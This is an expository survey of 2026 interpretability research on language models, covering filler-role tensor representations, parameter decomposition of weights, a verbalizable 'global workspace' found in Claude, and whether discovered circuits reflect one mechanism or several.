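Several papers from 2026 suggest that single directions are the wrong kind of basic part. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) begins with an old puzzle about word order. If a network represents a sentence by adding up one direction for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same representation. The network could distinguish them by using a separate direction for each combination of word and role, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object", but it would then need an enormous number of directions.

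They propose that networks build these combinations from two reusable ingredients, a filler (here a word) and a role (its position in the sentence). In a scheme that Paul Smolensky published in 1990, each filler and each role is a list of numbers. To combine them, one multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role, an operation called the tensor product, and then adds up the results for the whole sentence:

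$$\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

Suppose that cats are (1, 2), dogs are (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (1, 1). "Cats as subject" is then (1, 0, 2, 0) and "dogs as object" is (3, 3, 1, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences come out like this:

| | Adding the words | Combining words with roles, then adding |
|---|---|---|
| **Cats chase dogs** | (4, 3) | (4, 3, 3, 1) |
| **Dogs chase cats** | (4, 3) | (4, 1, 3, 2) |

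To test the idea, McCoy and colleagues fitted an equation of this form, plus a final linear transformation, to a network's internal activity. They then replaced the real activity with the equation's output and checked whether the network still gave the right answers. Ten networks trained to reverse lists of letters were still right at least 99.98% of the time when the roles were positions counted from both ends of the list. In a large language model, they could edit the activity for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

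Their best evidence against a separate direction for each combination is that the equation also worked for new combinations. For example, when they fitted it to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, it still described sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. If the direction for "scientist as subject" were unrelated to the others, they could not have predicted it.

Othello provides a similar case. Its board has 64 squares, each of which is empty or holds a piece of one of two colours. Earlier researchers had found 192 directions in a network trained on the game, one for each combination of square and state. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) replaced these with 64 lists of numbers for squares, three for states, and a rule for combining them. With this version they could read the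 board from the network with the same 99% accuracy, using about 58% as many constants. When they used it to change the board represented inside the network, the predicted moves changed almost exactly as the rules of Othello require. They could also recover the original directions from it.

Sparse autoencoders can still be useful under this proposal. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) constructed autoencoder features directly from fillers and roles, with one feature for each pair, such as "actor as subject". On simple sentences with a fixed structure, these features accounted for 96% of the variance on average, nearly as much as trained features. So "actor as subject" can be a real direction without being a basic unit, since it shares its filler with "actor as object" and its role with "chef as subject".

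Fillers and roles don't remove the choice of grain either. In most of this work, the researchers specified the roles in advance. McCoy and colleagues point out that a detailed set of roles can reproduce a simpler one, so a good fit doesn't show which set the network uses.

The proposal bears on the small language model that copies names and digits. At "Voss", the model's first attention head writes the mark "preceded by Mara", which looks like a filler (Mara) in a role (the preceding text unit). If every such mark were an unrelated feature, there would be as many types of mark as text units in the vocabulary. If the marks share a role, "preceded by Mara" and "preceded by gate" are two cases of one type, which supports treating the copying of names and digits as the same kind of process. But the process works on fillers and roles and is distinct from them, so some researchers divide up a network's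 weights instead of its activity.

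## Can a network be divided into subsystems?

A subsystem is a part of a system that carries out its own processes and interacts with the other parts. A network's weights are a natural place to look for subsystems, because they turn each layer's activity into the next layer's and stay the same from text to text.

### Strong connections and learned masks

One way to divide a network is to group neurons that are strongly connected to each other. In 2021 Daniel Filan and colleagues applied Simon's idea of near-decomposability to neurons, treating larger weights as stronger links. Trained networks usually divided into clusters more cleanly than untrained ones, and often more cleanly than random networks with the same distribution of weights. However, the researchers had to choose how many clusters to look for.

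Strong links don't necessarily mark a functional unit, though. A large weight has no effect while the neuron that feeds it is inactive, and two large weights can cancel each other out. The size of a weight is also partly arbitrary. In many networks, a neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying that neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes how strong its links look without changing what the network computes. Researchers can correct for this by putting all neurons on a common scale, but the corrected weights still don't show what a cluster does.

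Róbert Csordás and colleagues started from functions instead. They kept a trained network's weights fixed and learned a mask that set some of them to zero, so that the remaining weights could still perform one chosen part of the task. In one test, a network had to add two separate pairs of numbers. It mostly used different weights for the two additions, even though they were the same kind of process by function. A programmer would write one adding routine and use it twice.

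This method requires someone to choose the function first. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, raise two further objections to masks. First, a mask keeps or deletes whole weights, although one weight may serve several functions. Second, a mask is trained with all the weights outside it switched off. If those weights play no part in the function, leaving some of them partly on should make no difference, but the training doesn't ensure this.

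### Writing the weights as a sum

Parameter decomposition, named after another word for weights, doesn't require anyone to name a function in advance. It treats the weights as a sum of components and looks for a sum in which each input needs only a few of them. In the 2026 version, the components have to meet four requirements:

1. **They add up to the original.** Each layer's weights form one or more grids of numbers, called matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues write each matrix as

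$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each component $U_c V_c^\top$ reads from one direction in the activity, $V_c$, and writes to one direction, $U_c$. The leftover $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small.

2. **Few of them matter at once.** A second network estimates the importance $g_c$ of each component at each position in the text, from 0 to 1. A penalty keeps the total low.

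3. **The rest are dispensable in any combination.** The researchers multiply each component by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1. An important component therefore stays on, while an unimportant one may be on, off or partly on. The network's predictions should barely change.

4. **Each is simple.** Otherwise the whole network could count as one component.

The first requirement alone settles very little. Suppose a layer simply passes on two numbers unchanged. Its matrix is a sum of two components in many ways, including these:

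$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

If one of the two numbers is always zero, as in (3, 0) or (0, 5), the first division needs only one component at a time and the second needs both. If the two numbers are always equal or opposite, as in (3, 3) or (3, −3), the second division needs only one and the first needs both. The weights are the same in both cases, so the best division depends partly on the inputs the network receives.

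The third requirement detects components whose effects cancel out. If two components push the answer in opposite directions by the same amount, removing only one of them changes the answer even though removing both does not, so both count as important.

Braun and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. It used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to an output, and kept only the few that contributed most. Each component was as large as the whole network, so the method needed a lot of computing resources, and its results were sensitive to its settings. Later that year, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced it with stochastic parameter decomposition, which uses smaller components and tests them by removing random amounts of the unimportant ones. The 2026 version adds an algorithm that searches for the combination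 whose removal does the most damage, and another penalty on components that are active on many inputs.

The researchers first tried these methods on toy models with known answers. One model has to reconstruct five inputs after passing them through two neurons, so no neuron can correspond to a single input. The method still recovered a separate component for each input. It also recovered mechanisms spread across layers. Other researchers have used the stochastic method to find the induction heads in a small model trained to copy. These results are good evidence that the methods can find parts that don't line up with neurons or layers. They are weaker evidence about networks whose parts nobody knows, because researchers can't check whether they have chosen the right settings for those networks.

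### A language model in ten thousand parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the 2026 version to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They allowed 38,912 components, of which training left about 10,000 in use. On average, 205 of these mattered at any one position in a text. The researchers then tested how well the components predicted text without the leftover $\Delta$:

| What is switched on | Prediction error | Share of the original training that reaches this error |
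|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the components | 2.72 | 82% |
| The important ones, and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| The important ones only | 2.94 | 12% |

Together, the components nearly reproduce the model, but those marked as important on each text leave out a noticeable part of what it does. The search for damaging combinations made this clearer. After 20 steps, the predictions had moved moderately far from the original model's (a divergence of 0.83), and after 320 steps they bore no relation to them (40.2). Bushnaq and colleagues want robustness that is better than this but not perfect, because a long enough search can exploit random noise in weights that play no real part. They don't know how much robustness is enough, so they have no firm line between the components that take part in a process and those that don't.

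Their best evidence that the parts are not just a product of the settings comes from varying the number of components allowed. They trained the decomposition with half, one, two and four times the original allowance, and each time 6,500 to 7,000 components were active at least once per million text units. By contrast, when they trained transcoders, which imitate a layer's calculation using a dictionary of features, the number of features used grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. This is feature splitting, which also affects sparse autoencoders.

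The difference arises because the third requirement rules out a kind of splitting that dictionaries of features allow. Suppose we replace a component that handles all opening brackets with ten near-copies, one for each context. Only one copy is important on any text, so the penalty on importance doesn't rise. But the other nine must be harmless even when they are on, and they wouldn't be, because each would add nearly the same output again.

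The components also span attention heads, which earlier sections treated as units. For example, the model's second attention layer has a previous-token head, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that one query component and one key component together produce the same behaviour in several heads. Ablating that query component greatly reduced attention to recent positions, while ablating other query components had little effect. In the model that copies "Voss" after "Mara", counting heads might therefore give several markings where counting components gives one.

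As a further test, they edited a single component that is active at the start of emoticons such as ":)", changing its output so that the model would predict a surprised face, ":o", instead. The edit worked, which suggests that someone can change this part without rewriting the whole model. But they picked an easy example, and a standard fine-tuning method, given 947 examples, produced the same change with fewer side effects.

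### When do two components become one?

The number of components doesn't depend much on the allowance, but it does depend on the penalties. One penalty adds up the importance of every component at every position. The other, which is meant to encourage simplicity, charges more for components that many positions use. If a component is fully important at $N$ positions and unimportant elsewhere, the penalties are proportional to

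$$N \quad \text{and} \quad N \log_2(1+N)$$

Suppose two components each matter at 9 positions, 2 of which they share, and that their sum would still read from one direction and write to one direction. We could keep them apart or merge them into a component that matters at 16 positions:

| | Penalty on importance | Penalty on frequency |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept apart** | 9 + 9 = 18 | 2 × 9 × log₂ 10 ≈ 59.8 |
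| **Merged** | 16 | 16 × log₂ 17 ≈ 65.4 |

The first penalty favours merging the parts and the second favours keeping them separate. Merging scores better if the researchers give the second penalty less than about 0.36 times the weight of the first. So even with the same network and the same texts, the number of parts can depend on how the researchers weight the two penalties.

Many mergers are impossible at this stage because the sum of two components usually reads from or writes to more than one direction. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use a second procedure to group components into larger parts, which can span several matrices. Here too, a setting balances the number of parts against their complexity. They didn't tune this setting carefully and mostly studied the ungrouped components, which were already fairly easy to interpret.

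The grouping procedure also measures only whether components matter at the same position in a text. In the copying model, the marking and the look-up happen at different positions. The procedure can't detect that one regularly depends on the other, so it would tend to put them in separate groups however strong that dependence is.

The underlying idea is minimum description length, the principle that the best account of some data is the one that takes the least information to state. For a network, the description lists the components and specifies which of them matter on each text. If two divisions reproduce the network equally well under the same tests, the principle gives a good reason to reject the one with the longer list, because its extra distinctions don't improve the reproduction.

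The principle can't determine what we should describe, though. Bushnaq and colleagues want to understand the network's calculations, but their penalties measure the weights those calculations use. A few simple components can still interact in complicated ways. Bushnaq and colleagues call their measure a proxy, say they have no reason to think it is the best one, and point out that nobody has a general measure of how simple a component's calculations are.

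A short description can also reflect correlations in the data. If two components always matter on the same texts, grouping them shortens the description, even if an experimenter could change each without affecting the other. Similarly, someone who watched Roberts's rats under only one feeding schedule might mistake their clock and their pressing rate for one part.

Finally, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for brevity. When Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model closes an angle bracket, they found a set of just 14 components that predicted the bracket correctly with all the others turned off. The same set failed completely when the search algorithm selected which other components to leave on, and a set that passed this test was far larger. They suggest that future methods could offer a range of accounts, from a short one with a few major components to a long one that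 recovers the model's full performance. Readers would still have to choose the grain, but their choice would be explicit.

### A workspace in Claude

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) reports evidence of one large subsystem with a recognisable role. The idea comes from global workspace theory. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work separately, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace that they can all read. The paper gives posture and breathing as examples of what the brain handles outside this workspace, and a plan to go shopping as an example of what we can describe and control. It takes no position on whether models have experiences.

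Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activity that a model is ready to put into words. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a tiny change to the list of numbers $h$ at one position would change the final layer's list at that position and later ones. They then averaged the result over positions and 1,000 texts:

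$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t$$

Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's final scoring step gives one direction for each text unit in the vocabulary. Pushing activity in the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. The averaging is meant to separate a general readiness to say a word from whatever leads to the word in a particular text. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens and call the patterns that combine a few of these directions the J-space.

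They picked out the J-space by looking for content the model was ready to report, then tested whether it had four other properties of a workspace. The model should be able to bring a concept into the J-space on request, reason with its contents, use the same content for many purposes, and do routine work without it.

Their main method was to swap one direction for another during a forward pass. The model normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. "Spider" appears in the J-space during the pass, although it is in neither the text nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered 6. Such swaps changed the answer as predicted in 70% of 50 similar questions.

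Another experiment tested routine work. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while it read the question:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
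| Say whether the passage switches language partway | Yes | Yes |

The model evidently had information about the language outside the J-space too, and used it to write and to detect the switch. In a similar experiment on line lengths, the number of characters in a line was absent from the J-space when the model only had to break lines at the right width, but appeared there when the researchers asked the model for the number.

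To test whether any representation of a concept would have worked equally well, Gurnee and colleagues divided the activity for each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. But when the model was prompted to name something it was thinking of, swapping the inside part put the new concept among its top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the outside part. The 5% disappeared when the researchers stopped the outside swap from affecting the J-space indirectly. For questions with a hidden step, the figures were 61% and 28%, and blocking the indirect route reduced the 28% to 6%. This is strong evidence that the J-space has a special role in report and reasoning.

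### Where does the J-space end?

The J-space has at least three edges, and each involves a choice. The first is the number of directions that a pattern may combine. There are more text units than numbers in each list, so without a limit the directions could probably build any activity, and nothing would clearly fall outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues usually allow up to 25 directions, because about that many are active above chance at once, but they call the limit "somewhat arbitrary". The contrasts between inside and outside are large with 16 directions in one experiment and 25 in another, so they don't seem to depend on the exact limit.

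Several statistics suggest that the workspace also has edges in depth, beginning about 38% of the way through the layers and ending at about 92%, where the activity turns into a prediction of the next text unit. The researchers describe their choice of end point as somewhat post hoc. They have better evidence for the start, including a test that doesn't use the lens. They gave the model a blend of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ..." and varied the mixture. In early layers, the activity changed smoothly with the mixture. From around the 38% point, it settled close to the pattern for one country or the other.

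The vocabulary sets the third boundary. The lens has one direction per text unit, so it has no single direction for "prompt injection" and shows the concept as two separate words. It may also have several directions for one concept, such as one for "dog" and another for "Dog".

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, welcome the study as a landmark. They are especially impressed that the J-space arose from training without anyone designing it. They also point out a difference from the brain. Their theory predicts that the brain's workspace has its own neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else. The J-space can still be called a subsystem if a subsystem can be a pattern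 of use rather than a piece of hardware, but nobody can find its boundary by looking at the wiring alone.

Dehaene and Naccache also raise a question of grain about the J-space's contents. People can usually hold three or four items in mind, so 25 directions seems far too many, but the directions often belong to the same idea. When the model read "shark" in a list, the J-space filled with "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When it read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. The capacity is therefore much smaller than 25 if we count ideas instead of words.

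In the same collection, Butlin and colleagues accept that some of the model's representations have a privileged role, but doubt that these form a single system. The representations might enter and take effect through many unrelated mechanisms, and share little except that the lens picks them out. The lens selects directions with large effects on later output, so it is not very surprising that these representations are widely influential.

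Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence of shared machinery. They identified the 1% of attention heads that best relay J-space directions from one position to another. In a separate test, they planted a concept in the J-space and asked the model whether it noticed a foreign thought. The model reported the concept 54% of the time, but only 9% of the time when these heads were ablated. Ablating random heads caused no such drop. Butlin and colleagues find the case for relay heads suggestive but inconclusive, because the scores used to pick the heads are averages and the heads might carry only fragments of the J-space.

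Another experiment suggests that the J-space itself may have parts. The model read a passage that implied a concept, such as France, and was told either to name it or to avoid naming it. Removing the concept from the later workspace layers made the model less likely to name it under both instructions. Removing it from the earlier layers left naming almost intact, but made the model fail to avoid the name about five times as often. This meets only half of Sternberg's standard of separate modifiability for showing two distinct parts, because no change affected naming while leaving avoidance alone.

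Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work internally, is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate steps, but regards the J-space as an approximation of it. He and two colleagues repeated some of the experiments on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He reports that they reproduced the core findings, though the layers formed four or five overlapping bands instead of three clean ones. The edges of the bands may therefore vary from model to model. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because the model was weaker.

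The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel had already argued, in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, that an AI system's workspace might not have a definite boundary. He points out that nothing forces a designer or a training process to make information available either everywhere or nowhere. Some processes might read one region of a workspace and some another, with just enough sharing to make it indeterminate whether a workspace exists.

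The sharp switch between countries doesn't resolve this worry. It shows that a particular concept can enter the workspace quite suddenly, but the workspace may still lack a complete boundary. In a more relevant experiment, Gurnee and colleagues tested the same swap on different questions. When they replaced "France" with "China", the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent all changed to match. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, however, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swaps' strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or it may represent them inside it in directions that don't match the words. The experiment can't show whether the workspace's boundary is irregular or the lens puts it in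 the wrong place.

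## Does finding one circuit show that there is one mechanism?

A circuit is a set of components and connections that reproduces a network's behaviour on some task. One circuit may combine several mechanisms, and treating it as a single mechanism is then an error of lumping. Circuits that look different may also belong to the same mechanism, and treating them as separate mechanisms is then an error of splitting. Researchers who find a circuit often call it "the" circuit for the task, as if the network had only one way of doing it.

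### How researchers find a circuit

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) describes the usual procedure for finding circuits. The components are attention heads and MLPs. An MLP is a block of neurons that processes each position in the text separately. Since later components can use the output of earlier ones, researchers draw a connection from each component to every later one. This gives about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small and roughly a million in a model with 8 billion weights.

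1. **Choose a task and a dataset.** Each example pairs a normal text with a corrupted one that calls for a different answer. To study how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, researchers might pair "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet". They measure performance, $m$, as the probability of a plural verb minus the probability of a singular one.

2. **Score each connection.** In activation patching, they run the model on the normal text but make one connection carry what it would carry on the corrupted text. The change in $m$ is the connection's score. Because this takes a separate run for every connection, they usually estimate the scores instead:

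$$\text{score}(u \to v) \approx (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \nabla_v m$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sending component's outputs on the normal and corrupted texts, and $\nabla_v m$ is the sensitivity of $m$ to small changes in the receiving component's input. Scoring all the connections takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A more accurate version averages the sensitivity over several points between the two texts.

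3. **Average and select.** They average each connection's score over all the examples and keep the connections with the largest scores.

4. **Measure faithfulness.** They run the model again, with the circuit's connections carrying normal activity and all the others carrying corrupted activity, and calculate

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m_G - m_\varnothing}$$

where $m_C$ is the circuit's performance, $m_G$ is the full model's, and $m_\varnothing$ is the performance with everything corrupted. If these are 0.52, 0.7 and −0.5, faithfulness is 1.02 / 1.2 = 0.85, which is the level at which Hanna and colleagues stop adding connections. The score can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out connections that work against the right answer. It is negative if the circuit does worse than the fully corrupted model.

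### One circuit for two tasks

The averaging step treats every example as a case of the same process. Suppose connection P scores 10 on half the examples and 0 on the rest, and connection Q does the reverse. Both average 5, as would a connection that scores 5 on every example, so the averages don't show that half the examples never use P.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when a dataset deliberately mixes two tasks. In the arithmetic task, Llama 3.1 8B completed sums such as "10 + 50 =". In the entity-binding task, it read a list of objects and the boxes they were in, and then had to name the object in a particular box. The researchers found a circuit for each task and another for a half-and-half mixture, each time keeping the top 5% of connections:

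| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| **Arithmetic** | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| **Entity binding** | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| **Half of each** | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit does poorly on the other task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the arithmetic one, 55% are only in the entity-binding one and 2% are in neither. The mixed circuit looks like two mechanisms put together, but you can't tell this from its faithfulness.

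The mixed circuit also contains less than half of the arithmetic circuit's connections, yet it is just as faithful on arithmetic. So the arithmetic circuit probably includes many connections that aren't needed for the task.

The researchers also saw lumping in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 7B, and in GPT-2 it still appeared when they patched every connection directly. But it doesn't always happen. When they used the cruder estimate on Llama, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic and only 0.08 on entity binding, so the procedure had in effect found a circuit for arithmetic alone.

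Someone could argue that the mixed circuit is one mechanism with two branches, much as "follow procedure A or procedure B" might count as one algorithm. Faithfulness can't settle that dispute, because it measures only whether a set of connections is enough to produce the behaviour.

### Variants of one task

Even a dataset for a single task might contain examples that the model handles differently. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, the number of items or the kind of names, then tested how well the circuit for one variant worked on another. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit fell short of the second variant's own circuit by more than the choice of test examples could easily explain. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither.

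The seven pairs are the best evidence that one task can involve separate mechanisms, but they are not equally convincing. In one pair, GPT-2 had to work out who received a gift, and the people had either ordinary names or labels such as "Person X". The circuit for names scored 0.56 on labels, compared with 0.83 for the labels' own circuit. The circuit for labels scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit. A pair from Qwen is less convincing. The circuit for the eighth object in a list "failed" on the third object because it scored 0.96, while the third object's own circuit scored 1.08. But a score of 0.96 means the circuit recovered 96% of the model's performance, which is not a failure in any ordinary sense.

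The allowance for chance is also too narrow. It covers variation in the test examples but not in the circuits, which can vary a lot. When the researchers found circuits from two halves of the same data, the overlap was only 0.58. (Overlap here is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.)

To avoid lumping, Rai and colleagues suggest sorting the examples before averaging. Their method records which connections matter on each example, compresses this record to 20 numbers, and groups examples with similar records. The usual procedure then finds a circuit for each group. On mixtures of different tasks, every group contained examples of only one task. On the seven pairs that had failed to transfer, at least 87% of examples fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random grouping.

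The circuits for these groups gave weaker results. They separated the two variants clearly in four of the seven pairs and weakly in a fifth, while circuits from random groups did so in two. For the other 129 pairs, the method did not consistently do better than random grouping.

It also requires a choice of grain, because someone has to decide how many groups to look for. An automatic rule divided a mixture of two tasks into seven groups. Within single tasks, the rule produced too many groups, so the researchers set the number to match the variants they had made. This would be impossible for a dataset with unknown variants. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

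### Many circuits for one task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of the opposite error. The models read five words, then a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and had to predict the target. The words in each text were about equally common. The researchers compared four bands of word frequency and a control that drew on all four. Using three sets of texts for each condition and five Pythia models, they extracted 75 circuits.

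The circuits came from a method called ACDC, which starts with the whole network and tests connections one at a time, removing each one if its removal changes the model's predictions by less than a set threshold. These circuits made it look as if the models copied rare and common words differently. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, only 15% of the connections appeared in all five conditions.

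The researchers then tested the band-specific connections by adding them to the core that all five conditions shared. In the largest model, this raised accuracy almost as much on the other bands (by 0.733) as on the band the connections came from (by 0.756). The connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model with more than 70 million weights.

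Repeating the extraction with new texts from the same band also produced different circuits. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three extractions. But across all the models, circuits were about as accurate on the other sets of texts as on their own, with average ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

Redundancy would explain this. If two connections are interchangeable, removing one makes no difference as long as the other stays. ACDC may therefore remove either one, and a small difference between the texts can determine which one it keeps. Méloux and colleagues had already found many equally good circuits in tiny networks.

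A test that finds no difference is only useful if it would have found a real one. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks on a task with two rules. The network had to copy a word from the text after one cue, and ignore the text and use a memorised table after another. In six networks, ablation confirmed that the rules depended on different groups of components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different rules by 0.21. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as these.

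This is good evidence that the Pythia models don't have separate mechanisms for copying rare and common words. The evidence that they have only one mechanism, as the paper's title suggests, is weaker. If a model had two complete copying routes and used both for every word, its circuits would still transfer between bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues accept that their results are consistent with several independent pathways but don't establish that they exist.

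Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about redundancy in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched GPT-2 for circuits that identify who received something, and penalised any overlap with a circuit they had already found. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, shared only 96, yet each got every answer right with all other connections set to zero. The researchers conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways to do the task, and that this redundancy is part of how the model normally works.

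The first conclusion seems right if "doing the task" means doing it alone. The second conclusion is less secure. Removing the first circuit leaves 93% of the second in place, along with most of the network, but accuracy falls to 46%, about the same as guessing between two names. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial or the rest of the network interferes. Either way, the second circuit's success when running alone doesn't show that it does the same job in the full model.

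### Overlap, transfer and interchange

Overlap tests whether a search selected the same connections, which can depend more on the search method than on the task. In Li and Subramani's *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the circuits that two scoring methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while the circuits that one method found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms unless it is well below the overlap between repeated searches with the same method.

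A transfer test shows whether connections that are enough for one set of inputs are also enough for another. It doesn't show whether the connections do the same thing in both cases, which matters if processes of the same type must follow the same algorithm.

Interchange interventions come closer to testing that. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a model on words from one frequency band and replaced its activity at the last position with activity from a run on another band. In models with more than 70 million weights, the output matched the second run's target at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within a band.

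However, these swaps worked best late in the network, at layer 23 of 24 in one model, when the activity may already contain the answer. Someone adding on an abacus and someone adding on paper could swap their written totals without affecting what happens next, even though their methods differ. The experiment shows that the last layers treat rare and common words alike. To compare the earlier steps, researchers would have to swap an intermediate result, such as the information that a previous-token head passes to an induction head.

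Overlap and transfer can also give different answers about which tasks belong together. Hanna and colleagues tested an idea from neuroscience, that the brain regions for producing and understanding well-formed language are separate from those for reasoning and knowledge. They found circuits in five models for five "formal" tasks, such as making verbs agree with subjects, and five "functional" ones, such as naming a country's capital. These are the median results for pairs of different tasks:

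| | Two formal tasks | Two functional tasks | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overlap** | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| **Faithfulness on the other task** | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The overlaps hardly distinguish the formal tasks from the functional ones. But when Hanna and colleagues clustered the tasks by transfer, all the formal tasks grouped together, separately from the functional ones. They give a good reason to take transfer more seriously. Overlap counts every shared connection equally, while transfer depends more on the important ones. However, the transfer scores are very low, and a typical formal circuit recovers only 11% of the model's performance on another formal task. The formal tasks may therefore be more like each other than like the functional tasks without sharing a mechanism.

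### Connections, components and neurons

The size of the units also affects these results. Many researchers test a circuit by keeping whole components, including connections that the search didn't select. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried this on the core that all five of their conditions shared. Keeping whole components rather than only the selected connections raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest. Because the unselected connections can still contribute, a circuit that is missing most of what it needs can look almost complete.

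Li and Subramani compared circuits made of whole components with circuits made of single neurons. They found a circuit for each example of a task and measured how much of it belonged to the set of units that appeared in at least half of that task's circuits. The median share was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons. But the components were not specific to their task. Ablating another task's components reduced accuracy nearly as much as ablating the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points under their main scoring method. With neurons, ablating the task's own set reduced accuracy far more than ablating another task's. They conclude that components are too coarse to isolate the mechanism for one task, while neurons are too fine to describe the task in general.

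Hanna and colleagues found that the line between formal and functional tasks became clearer when they used whole components instead of connections. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with Li and Subramani's result because the tests differ. Li and Subramani removed each circuit from the model, whereas Hanna and colleagues kept the circuit and corrupted everything else. Hanna and colleagues also found that every MLP was in every circuit. If all tasks depend on these shared parts, removing them damages every task, but keeping them isn't enough to perform any particular one. Whole components can therefore look general when circuits are removed and specialised when only the circuit is kept intact.

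### Does one-way transfer mean that one process contains another?

Rai and colleagues most often found one-way transfer. In Llama, for example, the circuit for sentences with three names scored 0.98 on sentences with two, higher than the two-name circuit's own 0.90. The two-name circuit scored only 0.57 on three-name sentences. Rai and colleagues mention that handling three names may include everything involved in handling two, but also that the mechanisms may be distinct and partly overlap.

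A difference in circuit size can produce the same pattern. In most of the Pythia models, the circuits for copying rare words were larger than those for common words and contained most of the common-word circuits' connections. In the largest model, rare-word circuits were 92.1% accurate on common words, while common-word circuits were 71.7% accurate on rare ones. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the study on subject-verb agreement, circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the difference in transfer reversed in four of the five models. Size can't explain the example with two and three names, because each circuit contained 5% of the model's connections.

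Even so, a circuit is a set of parts, and a process is what happens when the parts run. A kitchen equipped for a three-course dinner can also be used to make an omelette, but cooking the dinner need not involve making one. To show that the three-name process contains the two-name process, researchers would have to find the steps of the two-name process in three-name runs. They could test for those steps with interchange interventions on an intermediate result.

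There may also be only one process. Some connections might take part in handling every sentence but make little difference to the answer when there are only two names, so they would score too low to be included in the two-name circuit. The one-way transfer would then reflect the examples the researchers used to find the circuits, rather than a larger process containing a smaller one.

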